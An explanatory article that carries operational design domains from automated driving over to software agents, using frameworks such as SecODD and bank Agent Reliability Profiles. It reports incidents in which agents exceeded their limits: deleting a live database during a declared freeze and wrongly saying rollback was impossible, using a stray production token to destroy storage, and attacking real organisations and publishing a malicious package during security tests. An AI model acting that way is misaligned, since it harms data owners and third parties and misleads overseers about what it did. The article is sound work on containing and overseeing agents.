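# Describing the operating domain of a software agent: what replaces road type, weather and speed

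## What an operational design domain is in automated driving

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that engineers design an automated driving system for, such as certain kinds of road, weather, speeds and times of day. The manufacturer writes these conditions down, tests the vehicle within them and shows them to whoever has to approve the vehicle. A low-speed shuttle on a fixed route may be safe there but dangerous on a motorway, and a buyer or regulator can see from its ODD that it was not designed for motorways.

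Companies now also deploy software agents. A software agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are functions or services that read or change something, such as a customer database. Agents also do well under some conditions and badly under others, but road type, rainfall and speed are useless for describing those conditions. An agent operating domain, meaning the stated conditions under which an agent should work, therefore has to list different ones. A car's ODD only has to describe where and when the car drives, because driving is its only task. An agent gets a new task with every request, in whatever words the person asking chooses, so its operating domain also has to describe the task.

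### Waymo leaves the freeway

On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars from the robotaxi company Waymo drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get round Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways on 11 November, and that the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued as before, at more than half a million a week.

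A manufacturer seeking a deployment permit must identify its vehicles' operational design domain (ODD), according to the California DMV. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the DMV's November order as a change to Waymo's permit that added a freeway restriction, so in legal terms the order narrowed the ODD. Before the order, the domain was very wide. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (August 2026) includes all roadway types (freeways by name), all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes for driverless cars is widespread snow or ice on the road. A map shows the permitted area, and Waymo may tighten the limits at certain times, in certain weather or around certain road features.

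There is no row for road works. The statement covers roads and areas "accessible for ride-hailing", and a coned-off lane is arguably not accessible, so a reader cannot tell from the document whether the closure at Burlingame was inside the domain.

Waymo had already tried a narrower fix after similar incidents in May. It paused freeway rides, made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but the DMV found that its cars kept entering construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles by 30 November. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. Waymo is still working on a repair and is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

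The fault involved closed lanes, which most freeway driving never encounters, so that remedy is much broader than the problem. But a car that fails to recognise a closed lane can't follow an instruction to stay out of it, whereas it can determine from a map alone whether it is on a freeway. The regulator and the company therefore fell back on a cruder boundary that the car could observe reliably, and gave up many ordinary trips as a result.

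### The definition

The usual definition of an ODD comes from J3016, the driving automation vocabulary published by the engineering society SAE International. According to the 2021 edition, as quoted by ASAM (an association that writes standards for automotive testing tools), an ODD consists of the operating conditions for which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". SAE's open-ended list of examples includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. California's regulation has much the same content and ends with a catch-all for "other domain constraints".

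An ODD is a claim about the conditions a product is designed to handle, so it doesn't change with the weather. ASAM complains that practitioners often use "ODD" for whatever conditions the car meets on the road. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) points out that an ODD therefore changes with every change to the sensors or the design, even if the roads stay the same. He also objects that SAE never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", which leaves engineering teams free to interpret the terms differently.

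### How ISO 34503 sorts the conditions

SAE's definition gives no guidance on how to write an ODD. The International Organization for Standardization provides guidance in ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which it intends mainly for systems at levels 3 and 4 of SAE's scale. A level 3 system drives but can call on a human to take over, while a level 4 system needs no human as long as it stays in its domain. A level 5 system could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits to describe.

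ISO sorts the conditions into a hierarchy with three groups at the top.

| Group | What belongs in it | Examples of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Things that stay in one place | Zones; the type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface of the drivable area; roundabouts and intersections; temporary structures |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, atmosphere and data links | Air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates, illumination, connectivity |
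| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Other road users (ISO's term is "traffic agents"); the subject vehicle itself |

Some of the classifications are not obvious. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery because they change but stay in place. Connectivity is grouped with weather, so losing a data link is the same kind of event as encountering fog. The domain also includes the car itself, mainly its speed. An annex to the standard describes operational design conditions, which add the vehicle's internal state to the ODD.

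Further down the hierarchy, the attributes are simple. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, wrote a template for ISO's attributes in a configuration language and filled in part of it for a road in Sweden. The template allows lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and the example road's lanes are 2.8 metres wide. The example domain includes ordinary traffic lanes, clear lane markings and traffic that keeps to the right, and it excludes blurred markings and bus, tram and cycle lanes. Every entry is a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a short list, so an engineer with a tape measure or a camera could check any of them on site. A condition such as "moderately complex tasks" for a software agent would be harder to check.

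### Design, target and current domain

ISO distinguishes the ODD from two other domains. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in the place where the operator will deploy the system, including any the system was not designed for. The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. For example, a robotaxi whose ODD excludes snow might operate in a city where it snows ten days a year. Snow is always part of its target domain, but is not part of its current domain on a dry day in June.

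ISO is not quite consistent about how the ODD and the target domain should relate. It says in one passage that the target domain is often larger than the ODD, and in another that the ODD can be expected to contain the target domain. These statements are compatible if the first describes what usually happens and the second states a requirement. For example, a city council that buys a shuttle service wants vehicles whose ODD covers the whole city. Where the target domain is larger, ISO calls for measures to address the risk in the part the ODD does not cover. ISO also accepts that in practice no ODD definition will cover every real-world attribute or event, so there is always some gap.

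Shakeri describes the relationship between the operational domain and the ODD in terms of sets. The world is described by *n* attributes, and each attribute *A*ᵢ takes its values from a set *D*ᵢ. For example, road type might be motorway, regional or rural; the presence of pedestrians is true or false; and speed is a real number. The operational domain is the product *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *D*ₙ, which contains every possible combination of values, and an ODD is a subset of it. That subset may well be infinite, but its specification is finite because it consists of statements of the form "attribute, comparison sign, value". At a given time and place, each attribute has a value, which makes each statement true or false. The car is inside its domain as long as all the statements are true, and a domain exit occurs when one becomes false.

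### Writing one down

Before writing any statements, whoever defines an ODD has to decide how to treat conditions the definition doesn't mention. A restrictive definition excludes anything it doesn't list, while a permissive one includes anything it doesn't rule out. ASAM's format allows either mode, and a writer can choose one for the whole domain or for single attributes, according to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025). Waymo's statement reads as permissive, with everything included except snow and ice.

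Under ISO's format, each statement is an inclusion, an exclusion or a conditional. Here is a short motorway ODD in that style. The motorway, the ban on pedestrians and the speed of 60 km/h come from Shakeri. The lines on light and rain are illustrations with arbitrary figures.

- Mode: restrictive
- Include: road type is motorway
- Include: road users are motor vehicles
- Exclude: pedestrians present
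- Include: speed of the subject vehicle is at most 60 km/h
- Include: illumination is daylight
- Include: rainfall is at most 7 mm/h
- Conditional: if rainfall is above 2 mm/h, speed is at most 40 km/h

This list does not include fog, and because the mode is restrictive, a car in fog is outside its domain. If only the first line were changed, to "permissive", the car would be allowed to drive into fog at 60 km/h.

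ISO also asks for objective boundaries. ASAM is stricter, requiring a writer to place every attribute of the chosen taxonomy inside or outside the domain, with a binary boundary between the two. A rain limit of "7 mm/h" meets this requirement, unlike "heavy rain". Waymo's approved domain fails it in its only weather exclusion, because no one can say at what point snow becomes "widespread". Shakeri's plain-English description allows speeds up to 60 km/h, but his formula requires a speed below 60, so a car doing exactly 60 is inside the domain under the description and outside it under the formula. The difference doesn't matter in his example, but it is typical of the discrepancies that arise when people turn prose into code.

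ASAM acknowledges that no taxonomy can list everything, so an ODD can be complete only relative to the taxonomy its author picked. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision systems for landing aircraft, raises a more difficult problem. Engineers often use machine learning because they cannot specify the domain in full and hope the system will learn it from examples, so the boundary in the ODD may differ from the boundary within which the trained model works reliably. A camera system might fail when low sun strikes wet asphalt, even though road, rain and daylight are all within their stated limits. The problem is worse for a language model, because nobody could describe its training data with a few dozen attributes.

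### PAS 1883 and OpenODD

The British Standards Institution (BSI) set out a hierarchical taxonomy for ODDs in *PAS 1883* (2020), which ISO drew on for ISO 34503. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is a guide to applying the ISO standard. It removes the material that ISO 34503 superseded and adds more on the grammar. Its scope, as described in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall in space and time. This detail matters because a rainfall limit of 7 mm/h means little unless it also specifies where to measure the rain and over how many minutes.

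The other document, OpenODD, deals with format. Skoglund and colleagues point out that the existing standards mostly rely on natural language and offer no standard way to pass an ODD from one program to another. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD on 3 April 2025 to fill that gap. Engineers can write its common data model as YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), as a spreadsheet or in ASAM's language for test scenarios, and translate between them. The model covers target and current domains as well as ODDs, so software can compare one with another.

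### Leaving the domain

No ODD covers every condition, so the system needs a way to respond when it reaches the limits of its ODD. ISO's answer is the minimal risk manoeuvre, which the driving system triggers and carries out itself to reach a minimal risk condition. This is the safe state for a vehicle that cannot continue, typically a standstill in a sensible place. Waymo's statement also commits that a car that meets conditions outside its operating parameters should be able to achieve a minimal risk condition, and that the system will also alert the trained driver if one is on board.

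For this to work, several steps have to succeed in order. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) separates them for automated trucks running between depots. The truck has to classify the conditions correctly, compare them with the permitted values and conclude that it has left its domain. That conclusion has to trigger the manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre has to end in a minimal risk condition. An operator can measure the last step by counting how many of the manoeuvres that began reached a safe state. This count misses any exit that the truck never noticed, because no manoeuvre began. The three cars that drove into the lane at Burlingame appeared to be operating normally, whatever the lane's legal status.

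Vehicles also have alternatives to stopping. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a line of research in which the vehicle monitors whether it is approaching a limit and reduces what it does before it gets there, for example by driving in a degraded mode or handing over some of the control. The paper argues that "operational" and "not operational" are too few states, because different faults leave different abilities intact.

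ISO 34503 specifies how to define an operational design domain. Its scope excludes procedures for testing against each attribute and requirements for monitoring it, both of which an operator would want. The manufacturer has to establish whether the vehicle can detect the limits of its domain.

### What a software agent is

A software agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and can only produce more text. The deployer (the company or person who puts the agent to work) gives the model instructions and connects it to tools, and a surrounding program runs a loop. The model receives a request and writes a call to a tool, such as a search for a customer's order. The program executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model has before it. The model then processes this longer text and generates the next step, perhaps a second search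 or a refund. The loop continues until the model indicates that the task is complete or something stops it. One continuous run is called a session. During a session, the context grows to include the deployer's instructions, the user's request, and any emails, web pages or records the tools have retrieved. Because all of this reaches the model as text, a retrieved email or web page can change the task the agent carries out. A car's camera also picks up billboards and stop signs through the same lens, but a billboard cannot change the car's destination.

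### Five questions for a condition

Each kind of condition in an operating domain is a dimension. Rainfall is one for a car, and data sensitivity might be one for an agent. The vehicle standards suggest five questions to ask about any proposed dimension. No standard lists them together, and the framing is this reference's own.

1. Does it describe the surroundings or the system? ISO keeps the two mostly apart, with the vehicle's own speed as the main exception. The separation is useful because the operator chooses the system and has to put up with the surroundings. With agents it is harder to maintain. A tool that gives access to a company's payroll is part of the equipment, and it is also the door to the place where the agent does its work.

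2. Does measured performance vary with it? Shakeri mentions that some standards might list the type of asphalt, because it affects handling, while others would leave it out as too fine a detail. Measurement can settle such disputes, provided that it looks at the conditions separately. Over more than 270 million driverless miles Waymo counts 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and the same fleet had eleven closed-lane incidents in under six weeks. An average over the whole domain says very little about its worst corner.

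3. Can the system, or someone watching it, measure the condition during operation? Closed lanes would have made an excellent exclusion on paper. A condition that only an investigator can establish afterwards may still belong in a test plan, but it cannot trigger a fallback.

4. Can its author state the boundary objectively? Two people with the same facts should reach the same verdict on whether the system is inside. For rain this takes a number, a place and a period of time. For a request in ordinary language it is unclear what the number would be a number of.

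5. What happens on exit? The answer for a car is usually some version of slowing down and stopping, and the road is then much as it was before. An agent can stop too, at once and at no cost in fuel. But if it stops after deleting the old records and before writing the new ones, it has not reached a minimal risk condition.

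## Cyber-defence agents: limits by target system and time window

Security teams have begun using software agents to help contain cyberattacks. An agent that detects signs of ransomware can cut a server off from the network before an analyst has finished reading the alert. It can also cut off a healthy server, causing an outage itself. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) borrow the ODD from vehicle regulation to settle in advance which defensive actions an agent may take on its own, on which systems and at what times.

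Two of the conditions that limit cyber-defence agents, target system and time window, are roughly equivalent to road type and time of day for a car. The target system is the computer system that an agent's actions change. The time window mostly depends on whether somebody is working on that system at the moment. Many companies already keep records of both, so these should be among the easier dimensions to write down.

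### A domain with four factors

Kang and colleagues call their domain a Security ODD and define it as a subset of a product of four sets:

ODD ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

*A* contains classes of asset, such as workloads (running programs and the machines they run on), identities (the accounts of people and programs), network segments and tiers of data. *T* contains time windows: supervised operation, approved periods with few changes, maintenance, and change freezes, when nobody may alter the live systems. *D* contains levels of data sensitivity, such as those in the Korean certification scheme ISMS-P, and using it requires that someone has labelled the data. *P* contains the agent's possible responses, and the definition lists seven: observe, alert, throttle, isolate, revoke, terminate and modify policy.

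Shakeri's ODD for vehicles is also a subset of a product, but his attributes mostly describe the road, while *P* describes what the agent does. A car does the same few things wherever it goes, so its ODD can leave them out. A cyber-defence agent's domain would be useless if it left out the agent's actions, because sending an alert and revoking a password have very different consequences. The idea of pairing a system's output with its surroundings is older than SecODD. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) defines the ODD of any computing system as a set of pairs (*u*, *c*), where *u* is the utility the system provides and *c* is the context in which it provides it. One of its examples is a network designed to carry 10 packets per second in interference of up to −30 dB.

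Kang and colleagues fill in their four factors for an imaginary company's security team. In substance, their table runs as follows.

| Factor | Authorised | Forbidden | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset class | Non-production machines; sandboxed identities | Production access roles; customer-facing services | The agent may isolate or revoke on authorised assets; on the others, two people must approve |
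| Time window | Supervised normal operation; approved low-change windows | Maintenance, migration, deployment, change freezes | If information about current changes is missing or stale, the agent may only advise |
| Data sensitivity | Public; internal; low ISMS-P level | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets | Sessions that touch sensitive data need explicit permission beforehand |
| Response | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate a single host | Revoke credentials across a whole tenant; change policy across tenants | A forbidden action costs the deployment its "safe harbour" |

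A tenant is one customer organisation's share of a cloud service. The safe harbour is a set of seven conditions, such as tamper-evident logs and rehearsed rollbacks. After an accident, a deployer can cite them as evidence of due care, but they give no legal immunity.

"Forbidden" is too strong a word for the third column, since two people can approve the isolation of a customer-facing service. "Not without a human" would be more accurate. The last row omits "terminate" and revoking a single account's credentials from both sides, although the first row seems to permit such revocation for sandboxed identities. Whether the agent may terminate a process depends on whether the domain is restrictive or permissive, which the table doesn't specify.

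### What four separate lists cannot express

The second and third columns of the table give a pair of lists for each factor. A domain made up only of these lists could not express the rule that matters most in practice, that a response may be allowed on one asset but not on another.

An agent that protects a test server and a production server, and can either raise an alert about a server or isolate it, has four possible combinations of asset and response. A sensible company permits three of them by letting the agent raise alerts about either server but isolate only the test server. Separate lists of permitted assets and permitted responses can't express this rule. The asset list must include both servers because the agent may raise alerts about both, and the response list must include isolation because the agent may isolate the test server, so together the lists also permit isolating the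 production server. A subset of the asset-response combinations can exclude that one.

The gap grows quickly with more values. If each of the first three factors has four classes and there are still seven responses, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 7 = 448 combinations, and each is either inside or outside the domain. Four lists would require only 19 decisions, one per entry, but they can describe at most 15 × 15 × 15 × 127 = 428,625 different non-empty domains. The 448 combinations have 2⁴⁴⁸ possible subsets, a number with 135 digits.

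In practice, a security team would write rules that each cover many cells, like the conditional statements in ISO 34503, because deciding 448 cases one at a time and rechecking them after every network change would be too much work. The "effect" column already contains such rules. Its first entry links assets to responses, and its second links time windows to how much the agent may do alone. Most of the product's extra expressive power comes from that column, but the column is written in ordinary prose, so a program could not yet evaluate the example.

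### Widening the domain in an emergency

The example domain doesn't let the agent isolate production systems on its own, yet ransomware does most of its damage there. Kang and colleagues therefore add a predicate, Φ(*ω*, *c*), which can temporarily admit a combination *ω* based on the observable context *c*. The context includes how severe the incident is, how trustworthy the software supply chain is and how recent the latest attestation is, an attestation being proof that a system is in its intended state. A severe ransomware indicator together with a recent attestation might temporarily allow the agent to isolate a production machine.

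As written, the definition doesn't quite do this. It takes *ω* from the Security ODD, and a predicate on combinations already inside the domain can only narrow it. The ransomware example makes the intention clear, but an engineer who implemented the formula literally would build an agent that never gets its emergency powers. To widen the domain, *ω* has to range over the whole product, which is an easy fix.

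A more serious problem with the idea itself is that an alarming observation loosens the agent's limits, whereas heavier rain tightened them in the motorway example. The agent can therefore gain power just when it has misunderstood the situation, and someone who wants a company's production server offline has a reason to imitate ransomware on it. Kang and colleagues do list the adversarial environment among the limits of the vehicle analogy, noting that attackers may also target the logs and guardrails.

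An agent outside its domain can keep working with less authority. SecODD has four control states. In the advisory state, the agent proposes actions and a human decides. In the two automated states, it acts alone, taking reversible measures in one and high-impact measures in the other. The fourth state is a halt, which cuts the agent's authority to a minimum. When information is missing, the agent usually falls back to the advisory state. Stopping is not a minimal risk condition for a defence agent, because a real attack would continue. But the advisory state is safe only if someone competent is reading the advice. SecODD quantifies this as *P*ᵢₙₜ, the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time. A company would estimate it from its logs of acknowledged alerts, its on-call records and the availability of its override channels.

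### The migration and the lockout

In the first of SecODD's two scenarios, an agent detects a program renaming files in bulk on a critical application server. Ransomware does this when it encrypts a disk. The agent isolates the server from the network, ends the open sessions and freezes the account that the server's software runs under. But the renaming was part of a migration the company had approved, and the quarantine takes down a service customers use.

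The declared domain did not encode the migration window, and Kang and colleagues conclude that the action was outside the domain. That follows only if missing information counts as "outside". Under a permissive reading, the agent could have gone ahead because the domain contained nothing about migrations. Their remedy makes the stricter rule explicit by dropping the agent to the advisory state when it lacks current information about changes. The agent must also have two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything, and it loses its authority to act alone if false alarms recur on the same class of critical asset. In this scenario, the customers lose their service even though the other three checks in the audit pass (complete evidence, timely human override and working rollback).

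The paper classifies the agent's state here as "reversible automated", but it also gives freezing a service account on a critical workload as an example of a high-impact action, which would have required authorisation in advance. If the same action can be classified inconsistently within one paper, security staff under pressure will classify it inconsistently too.

In the second scenario, an agent that protects login credentials can revoke them for a whole tenant because of misconfiguration or excessive permissions. Maintenance work has left some clocks slightly wrong. One-time login codes depend on the time, so correct codes start to fail, and the agent mistakes the burst of failures for an attack with stolen passwords. It revokes everyone's credentials, and the human hears about it only afterwards. SecODD's remedies are to remove tenant-wide revocation from the agent's default powers, to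 require approval from both the security supervisor and the owner of the identity system, and to drop to the advisory or halted state whenever a maintenance flag or a clock anomaly is active. Limiting the rate of login attempts or blocking particular sources would have contained a real attack with much less damage.

A calendar of planned changes would have been enough to prevent the first accident, since someone had approved the migration and presumably recorded it. It might not have prevented the second, because the clocks could have stayed wrong after the maintenance finished on schedule, when the calendar would have shown normal operation. A time window can be measured about as accurately as a company keeps its records, but the condition that makes the agent err may outlast the window. The remedy therefore has to include a direct check of the clocks.

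After an incident, SecODD also uses the domain to structure the argument about responsibility:

*L* = α · [action outside the domain] + β · (1 − *P*ᵢₙₜ) + γ · [safe-harbour conditions broken]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, and policymakers choose the weights. A higher *L* means a stronger case for holding the deployer responsible. The migration case scores mainly on the first term, while the lockout scores on the first two. *L* does not calculate damages, and its weights still need to be calibrated for each sector.

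Kang and colleagues assumed the facts of both scenarios and applied their own rules to them, so the passes and fails do not measure how any deployed system performs. SecODD does not show how often containment agents err during maintenance, or whether they make more mistakes then than at other times. They probably do, but a regulator asked to approve such a domain would want measured error rates.

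### Sandbox, staging and production

The first row of SecODD's table uses a distinction that software teams made long before they had agents. Teams try out changes in a sandbox, rehearse them in staging (a copy that resembles the live system), and then release them to production (the live system). These three environments differ in four ways.

| | Sandbox | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
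| Data | Invented or disposable | Invented, or copied from production | Real |
| Undoing a mistake | Throw it away and start again | Rebuild the copy | Restore from a backup, if there is one |
| Credentials | Should open nothing outside | Should open only the copy | Open the live system |
| Who suffers | Nobody | Colleagues | Customers and other outsiders |

These usually go together, which is why a single word like "staging" can stand for all of them, but there are exceptions. Breaking a staging system filled with copied customer records does no harm, but leaking those records does. A sandbox with an open internet connection is not actually isolated. Limiting an operating domain to "staging only" therefore makes at least four claims, and someone has to check each of them.

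In July 2025, none of the four held for a database that an agent was supposed to leave alone. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze". The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

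The freeze existed only as text. SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters, but the agent could still write to the database. A platform can enforce a time window by suspending write access until the freeze ends. Without that, the window depends on the agent's compliance. The target systems were not separated either. Preview and development shared one database with the live app, which SaaStr's team had never imagined, so even an agent that scrupulously kept to development would have been working on live data.

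Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separation was in beta within days. Under Replit's current published rules, the agent can change the development database but not the production one, and for most apps it can view live data through a read-only copy. However, when a user publishes an app, Replit carries the agent's changes to the database structure over from development to production. It flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial run on a copy and waits for the user's approval. If the user does not confirm that a column was renamed rather than deleted, the data in it is lost.

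### A staging task with a production key

Separate databases would not have helped PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Techzine reports that in April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working on a task in staging when it ran into a credentials problem and tried to solve it by itself. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project or to one environment within it. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, but Railway recovered the database.

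The agent was assigned to staging but could reach production. Its operating domain depends on what it can reach, so a deployer who writes "staging only" has to check what every credential on the machine can open, including those nobody meant the agent to have. Like the payroll tool mentioned earlier, a credential belongs to both the system and its surroundings.

Deleting a volume was also more dangerous for an agent than for a person. A person using Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to that interface. This doesn't change the boundary between staging and production, but it makes crossing it less harmful, which is probably the more dependable of the two kinds of fix. How far an action can be undone is a separate dimension of the operating domain.

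*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists irreversible actions taken on production systems by agents from several vendors, including Replit, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Cursor. The problem therefore isn't limited to one product, but we can't tell from the list how common such accidents are, because nobody has counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Keeping agents out of production makes some failures harder for them to diagnose. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) studied a team whose agent had full developer access in the development environment but only narrow access to production. The agent wrote database queries, and a human ran them through a read-only channel. It could inspect the servers but not restart them. The failures under study appeared only with production's data and its many simultaneous users, so the agent could read all the code and still not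 find out what had happened. California made a stricter version of the same trade-off when it barred Waymo from freeways.

### Whose job it is to know

An agent has no map, so it has to infer where it is from names, addresses and its instructions, which are poor evidence. On Replit, both databases use the same variable name, `DATABASE_URL`, but its value differs between environments. Another variable can be set to "production" in the workspace where people develop, because it describes Replit's own platform and not the user's app. Until June 2026, some users who had copied an older app also shared its database, possibly without knowing it. In the debugging study, a person manually switched the agent's server tool from one environment to another.

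Abdelwahab explains the PocketOS deletion by saying that a human knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the interface treats them alike, but an agent often doesn't. When Crane asked the agent for its own account, it replied that it had assumed the wrong environment and guessed instead of checking, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. A language model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what caused the action. A series of accidents in security testing later in 2026 provided better evidence.

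Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's AI models had to break into a fictional firm's machine and retrieve hidden text. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic first judged that this was closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had reason to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise.

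A longer investigation changed that view. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise output from a real system, but what it had already read and done led it to explain the evidence away.

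Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcript with changes. Shortly before the model committed to the malicious package, the researchers added realistic signs of a production system. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, as before. The researchers then tried a blunt line stating that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. The model never continued the upload by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last in the context, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

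These results come from editing one model's transcript, in a task that consisted of attacking things, with the usual safeguards off. Mythos 5 also did unusually badly in a simulated version of the incident, taking a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, against about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The result is still useful to anyone drafting an operating domain, because a statement about the target system worked best when it was unambiguous and came just before the action. A paragraph at the top of the instructions is not close to the action, and in this case it was also false.

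An agent may attack a system even when it recognises that the system is live. Claude Opus 4.7 understood that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, because it assumed that a reachable company with the same name as the fictional one must be part of the exercise. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers a similar episode in which the internet connection was deliberate. In 10 of 122 test runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's analysis so far gives "a mixed picture" of whether the agents knew they were acting in the real world.

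Models also suspect that they are being tested when they have been told they are in deployment. In the experiments in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), they put the probability of a test at between 15% and 55%. An agent that wrongly doubts it is in deployment may treat a customer's real database as part of a test.

Models do pick up on crude tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that models show signs of suspecting a test 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment evaluations as in real traffic. In simulations built to resemble real use, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. Such realism helps testers, but staging is also a simulation of this kind, and the more closely it matches production, the fewer clues an agent has to tell which of the two it is in.

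The task itself can also make an agent suspect a test, sometimes wrongly. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes this suspicion from suspicion caused by the environment, and notes that some high-stakes tasks hardly occur in deployment yet, so a model given one could reasonably suspect a test. If such a task does come up on a live system, the agent has its strongest reason to think the situation isn't real when a mistake would do the most harm.

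The platform is better placed than the agent to identify the target system, because it issues the credentials and routes the connections. It can state plainly in every tool result what the target system is, and refuse the call if that system is out of bounds. But it has to establish what the system is by testing. Anthropic and the partner that built its test environments both believed that the machines were offline, and told the models so as a fact. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment before the first run could have shown them that they were wrong.

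## The Agent Reliability Profile: surroundings versus system configuration

Kang and colleagues put a defence agent's responses in the same domain as the servers it protects. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) instead propose that banks write a standard document for each agent they run, with its surroundings and its permitted actions under separate headings. MLCommons, a non-profit organisation, sponsored the working draft, which appeared in September. Hsu is a former acting Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main US bank supervisors. Banks and their examiners already lacked a shared vocabulary for describing AI agents when, in April, the US banking agencies excluded agents from their guidance on managing model risk. The exclusion also left it unclear what supervisors expect of banks that use agents.

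Whether an agent's tools are classed as part of its surroundings or part of its system configuration affects who has to report a change to a tool and how much testing the bank has to repeat afterwards.

### The claim and its parts

An Agent Reliability Profile makes one claim about a deployment *D*, that the agent works reliably within this scope:

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

*T* is the autonomy tier, *O* is the ODD, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and *C* is the control envelope (the containment around the agent). The claim no longer holds if the agent operates outside any of them. A deployment is a particular model version with its tools, credentials and settings, so a bank that runs the same product in a sandbox and in production needs two Profiles.

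Hsu and colleagues want every part of the claim to be refutable by a test. The claim about actions fails if the agent's credentials allow a class of action outside *A*⁺, even if the agent never uses it. The claim about the domain fails if the agent keeps operating after leaving it, and the claim about the envelope fails if a documented control is missing from the running system.

The ODD covers the use case, the data, the operational scope, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. The draft lists 52 candidate uses, such as mortgage origination and trade surveillance. Cost of failure is a strange part of the ODD because testers can use it to decide how strict to be, but an agent can't observe it or move outside it.

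The draft lists 55 controls in six layers for the control envelope, including spending caps, network restrictions and a kill switch. Hsu and colleagues leave the choice of envelope to the bank, and the Profile records whether that envelope really exists.

### How much the agent does alone

Autonomy is separate from the domain, just as SAE's levels are separate from the ODD. At tier T0, an agent can only read and suggest. At T1, it helps with single actions that a person starts. At T2, it carries out a task of several steps, but a person approves every material action. At T3, it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or when a defined hazard comes up. At T4, nobody approves actions as they happen, so software has to block actions outside the envelope and the system has to bring itself to a tested safe state. Status U is for deployments whose limits nobody has specified.

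A system can have a high tier and a very narrow scope. For example, card-fraud systems that decline a payment within milliseconds are at T4, but they can act only within preset rules.

The boundary between T2 and T3 depends on how reviewers behave. If the approval log shows them accepting everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as T3, whatever its settings. They suggest testing for this by slipping harmless but wrong proposals into the queue, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. An agent can therefore change tier because its reviewers have grown used to it, even if its software and surroundings stay the same.

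SecODD also uses the labels T1 to T3, but with different meanings. A SecODD agent at T2 takes reversible measures on its own, while a T2 agent at a bank has to ask first. A company using both schemes would need to keep the two sets of labels distinct.

### Twelve classes of action

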